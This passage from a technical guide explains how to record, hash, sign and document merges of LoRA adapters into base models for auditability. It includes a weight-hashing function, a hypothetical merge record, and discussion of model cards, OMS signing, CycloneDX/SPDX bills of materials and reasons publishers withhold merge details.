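The record needs the base model's revision as well as its name, because a repository on the Hugging Face Hub can change after the merge and the revision identifies one exact version. Repositories also disappear. In *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) mapped how public models descend from one another and found that 1,612 of 33,870 original models were no longer on the Hub. One of them, a repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references. If the record includes a hash, an auditor can confirm that a copy from another source matches the base model used in the merge.

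Ordinary file hashes can differ even when the weights are identical, so the function below hashes the weights themselves:

```python
import hashlib
from pathlib import Path
import torch
from safetensors import safe_open

def weights_hash(folder):
    lines = []
    for path in Path(folder).glob("*.safetensors"):
        with safe_open(path, framework="pt") as f:
            for name in f.keys():
                t = f.get_tensor(name)
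                data = t.flatten().view(torch.uint8).numpy()
                digest = hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()
                lines.append(f"{name} {t.dtype} {tuple(t.shape)} {digest}")
    return hashlib.sha256("\n".join(sorted(lines)).encode()).hexdigest()
```

### A filled-in example

This record describes a hypothetical merge of two adapters, one trained on billing questions and one on a polite tone. The hashes are shortened here, but a real record should include them in full.

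```yaml
base:
  repo: example/base-8b
  revision: 4f1c9e27...
  weights_hash: 91d0b3aa...
adapters:                            # in merge order
  - repo: example/billing-lora
    revision: c07a51de...
    adapter_model.safetensors: 5be2f410...
    adapter_config.json: e83d9c06...
    settings: {r: 16, lora_alpha: 32, use_rslora: false}
  - repo: example/tone-lora
    revision: 18b6e2f9...
    adapter_model.safetensors: a94c07d3...
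    adapter_config.json: 27f5b81c...
    settings: {r: 8, lora_alpha: 8, use_rslora: false}
merge:
  steps: add_weighted_adapter, then merge_and_unload
  combination_type: cat
  weights: [0.7, 0.3]
  density: none                      # cat does not prune
  seed: none                         # cat uses no random numbers
  device: cpu
  precision: float32
  saved_as: bfloat16
  script: {file: merge.py, sha256: 60dd12be...}
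software:
  peft: 0.20.0
  all_packages: requirements.txt     # output of pip freeze
result:
  weights_hash: d2387c4f...
evaluation:                          # percent correct
  tests:               [billing (500 questions), GSM8K]
  base:                [61.2, 70.4]
  billing alone:       [84.0, 68.9]
  tone alone:          [60.8, 70.1]
  combined, unmerged:  [80.2, 69.3]
  merged, reloaded:    [80.0, 69.2]
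```

Writing "none" for the density and seed lets an auditor distinguish an unused setting from one that somebody forgot to record. The scores show that most of the billing adapter's gain survived and that the merged file performs about as well as the unmerged combination. The small drop on GSM8K, which could be noise, was already there with the billing adapter alone.

A record proves the recipe only if someone can rerun it and get the same weights. Until someone does, the record may be wrong even if its author is honest. In the October 2024 version of PEFT, for example, reusing an adapter name kept the old combination, so a record could list coefficients that the merge never used. Rerunning the script in a fresh session would give a different hash and expose the mistake. The best time to rerun it is before publication, while the files and software are still at hand.

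A detailed record can also explain results that look suspicious. When Bin Adil and Aamir fitted NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, the mixture they found in its normalisation layers differed from the one in its large matrices. The published recipe explained the difference, since its author had mixed the normalisation layers in equal parts and varied the proportions elsewhere.

### Model-card fields

Every Hub repository can have a model card, a README file with a block of metadata at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the `base_model` field takes one model's identifier or a list of them. The Hub infers whether the new model is an adapter, a merge, a quantised copy or a fine-tune, and the uploader can also set this by hand. The guide's example of a merge lists two complete models, and it doesn't cover merged adapters. A reasonable entry for the example above would be:

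```yaml
base_model:
- example/base-8b
- example/billing-lora
- example/tone-lora
base_model_relation: merge
```

The card has structured fields for training datasets and evaluation results, but the guide describes none for revisions, coefficients, merge order or seed. The full record can go in a separate file in the repository, linked from the card.

Most models on the Hub don't document their parents. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues estimated that over 60% of the Hub's family tree was unknown, mainly because uploaders had left out the parent. They had labels for only about 400,000 links among 1.5 million models.

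A model card can leave out the base model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. They also found that cards tend to get shorter, and more often come from templates, as models get further from the original. Merged models are among these descendants, so their documentation is likely to be sparse.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) concludes that people rarely trace a model's lineage because the documentation is incomplete, not because they aren't interested. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* confirms that a card is optional. The Hub also doesn't verify the `base_model` field, and the audit of public adapters showed that a declared base can be wrong.

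### Signed files

A digital signature lets users check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a common way to sign models. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs this manifest, so changing any listed file makes verification fail. If the merge record is in the same folder, the signature covers it too, so verification also fails if anyone later changes the record.

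The signature is not evidence that the recipe is true, because a publisher can sign a false record. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says the project is still "building towards" traceable origins.

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF lists Google's Kaggle among the platforms that have integrated model signing. These examples don't show how many people who merge adapters sign the results.

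### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that software can read. Two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, cover AI models. Both can hold a merge record, but neither has standard fields for most of it.

CycloneDX is better for recording a model's parents. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* puts the parent model in a list called `pedigree.ancestors`, with its version and links to its own documentation. The same list could hold the base and both adapters. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* adds properties for the tuning method, with values such as `lora` and `qlora`, and for the number format of the weights. It has no properties for the combination type, coefficients, density or seed. A publisher can invent a property such as `cdx:ai-ml:model:parameter:_undefined:merge_weights`, but other people's software won't be able to interpret it. Even a standard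 property can cause confusion, since one is named `tune_method` in the taxonomy's table and `tuning_method` in its examples.

SPDX requires less information about a model's origins. A record that conforms to its AI profile must give each model one declared licence (the one its publisher states) and one concluded licence (the one the record's author believes applies), but it doesn't have to name the base model. Merge coefficients could go in the profile's *hyperparameter* field, which holds name-and-value pairs. The SPDX Build profile suits a merge better because it has fields for build parameters, a hash of the configuration file and the system's environment variables. The first release candidate for SPDX 3.1, which updates the AI profile, came out for testing in January 2026.

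Both formats have institutional support. Ecma International, a standards body, adopted CycloneDX 1.7 as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), and JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial catalogue that exports both. But their usefulness depends on the information people enter. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that these standards will "remain theoretical concepts" for auditors until missing data can be reliably recovered.

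In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic generator to create AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hub models with more than 100 downloads each. The average record scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every record had the fields that the format requires, but the model-card category, which includes datasets and limitations, averaged only 19.5%. The study shows how little a tool can fill in afterwards from a typical repository, but not how many publishers issue a record, because the researchers generated the records themselves.

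The merge script should therefore write the record as it runs, so that the record doesn't depend on anyone's diligence. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues expect that forcing people to document their models would fail, as they believe it has for computer code. Erfan and colleagues describe systems that go further, including AIBoMGen, which produces a signed record during training, and Atlas, which uses secure hardware to attest to each step. With a similar system for merging, outsiders who can't rerun the merge could rely on the hardware's attestation.

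### Three ways to release a merge

What an outsider can check depends on which files the publisher releases:

| Check | Merged file alone | Merged file with its record | Base with separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's behaviour | yes | yes | yes, with the adapters attached |
| Find the total weight change | after identifying the base | yes, if the base is available | yes |
| Examine each adapter's update | rarely | if the adapters are available | yes |
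| Confirm the recipe | no, though a fit may suggest one | by a rerun, if the adapters are available | only if the publisher adds a recipe and the merged file's hash |
| Remove one adapter and retest | rarely | if the adapters are available | yes |
| Inspect the exact merged weights that users run | yes | yes | no |

Separate adapters allow the most checks, but they aren't a full substitute for the merged file. If a company serves a merged model and publishes only the base model and adapters, outsiders may test a model slightly different from the one served, as Gupta and colleagues' parity test showed. The most auditable release includes the merged file, the merge record and the adapters.

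### Reasons to withhold information

Saving storage is the weakest reason to discard an adapter after merging. Keeping the 13 MB mathematics adapter mentioned earlier would add less than 0.1% to the size of a 16 GB merged model. A copy of the base model takes much more space, but if the base is public, recording its revision and hash is usually enough.

Licensing may prevent a publisher from redistributing someone else's adapter, but it is a weaker reason to leave out the adapter's name. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text and keep its notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models they checked lacked the full licence text. Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to become more permissive from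 parent to child model, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Some publishers may therefore avoid keeping a record because it would reveal a breach, which is a good reason for users to ask for one.

Trade secrets are the strongest reason to withhold merge records, at least when the adapters are private. Even then, withholding the adapters hides only how the total update divides among them, because anyone with the base model can subtract its weights from the merged model's to get the total. If the adapters are public, an outsider can often recover the coefficients by fitting, as with Monarch-7B, so the recipe is hardly secret.

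A publisher who won't release an adapter can still publish its hash. Outsiders learn nothing useful about the weights, but if the publisher later gives the adapter to a court or regulator, the hash shows whether it is the same file. Hashing a short merge recipe is less safe, because someone could guess the recipe. Two coefficients between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, have only 10,201 possible combinations, which a computer can hash almost instantly. Adding a long random number to the recipe before hashing prevents this, as long as the publisher keeps the number secret until it reveals the recipe.

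A hash doesn't let anyone audit the merge in the meantime, but the publisher could give the base, adapters and record to an independent third party. This is most useful if the third party reruns the merge when it receives the files and publishes whether the weights match. It should also keep a copy of the software environment, since the same library versions may be hard to install a few years later. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute that lacked such a party. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, where unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying the model, the group's repository went offline, and no neutral party could rerun the comparison.
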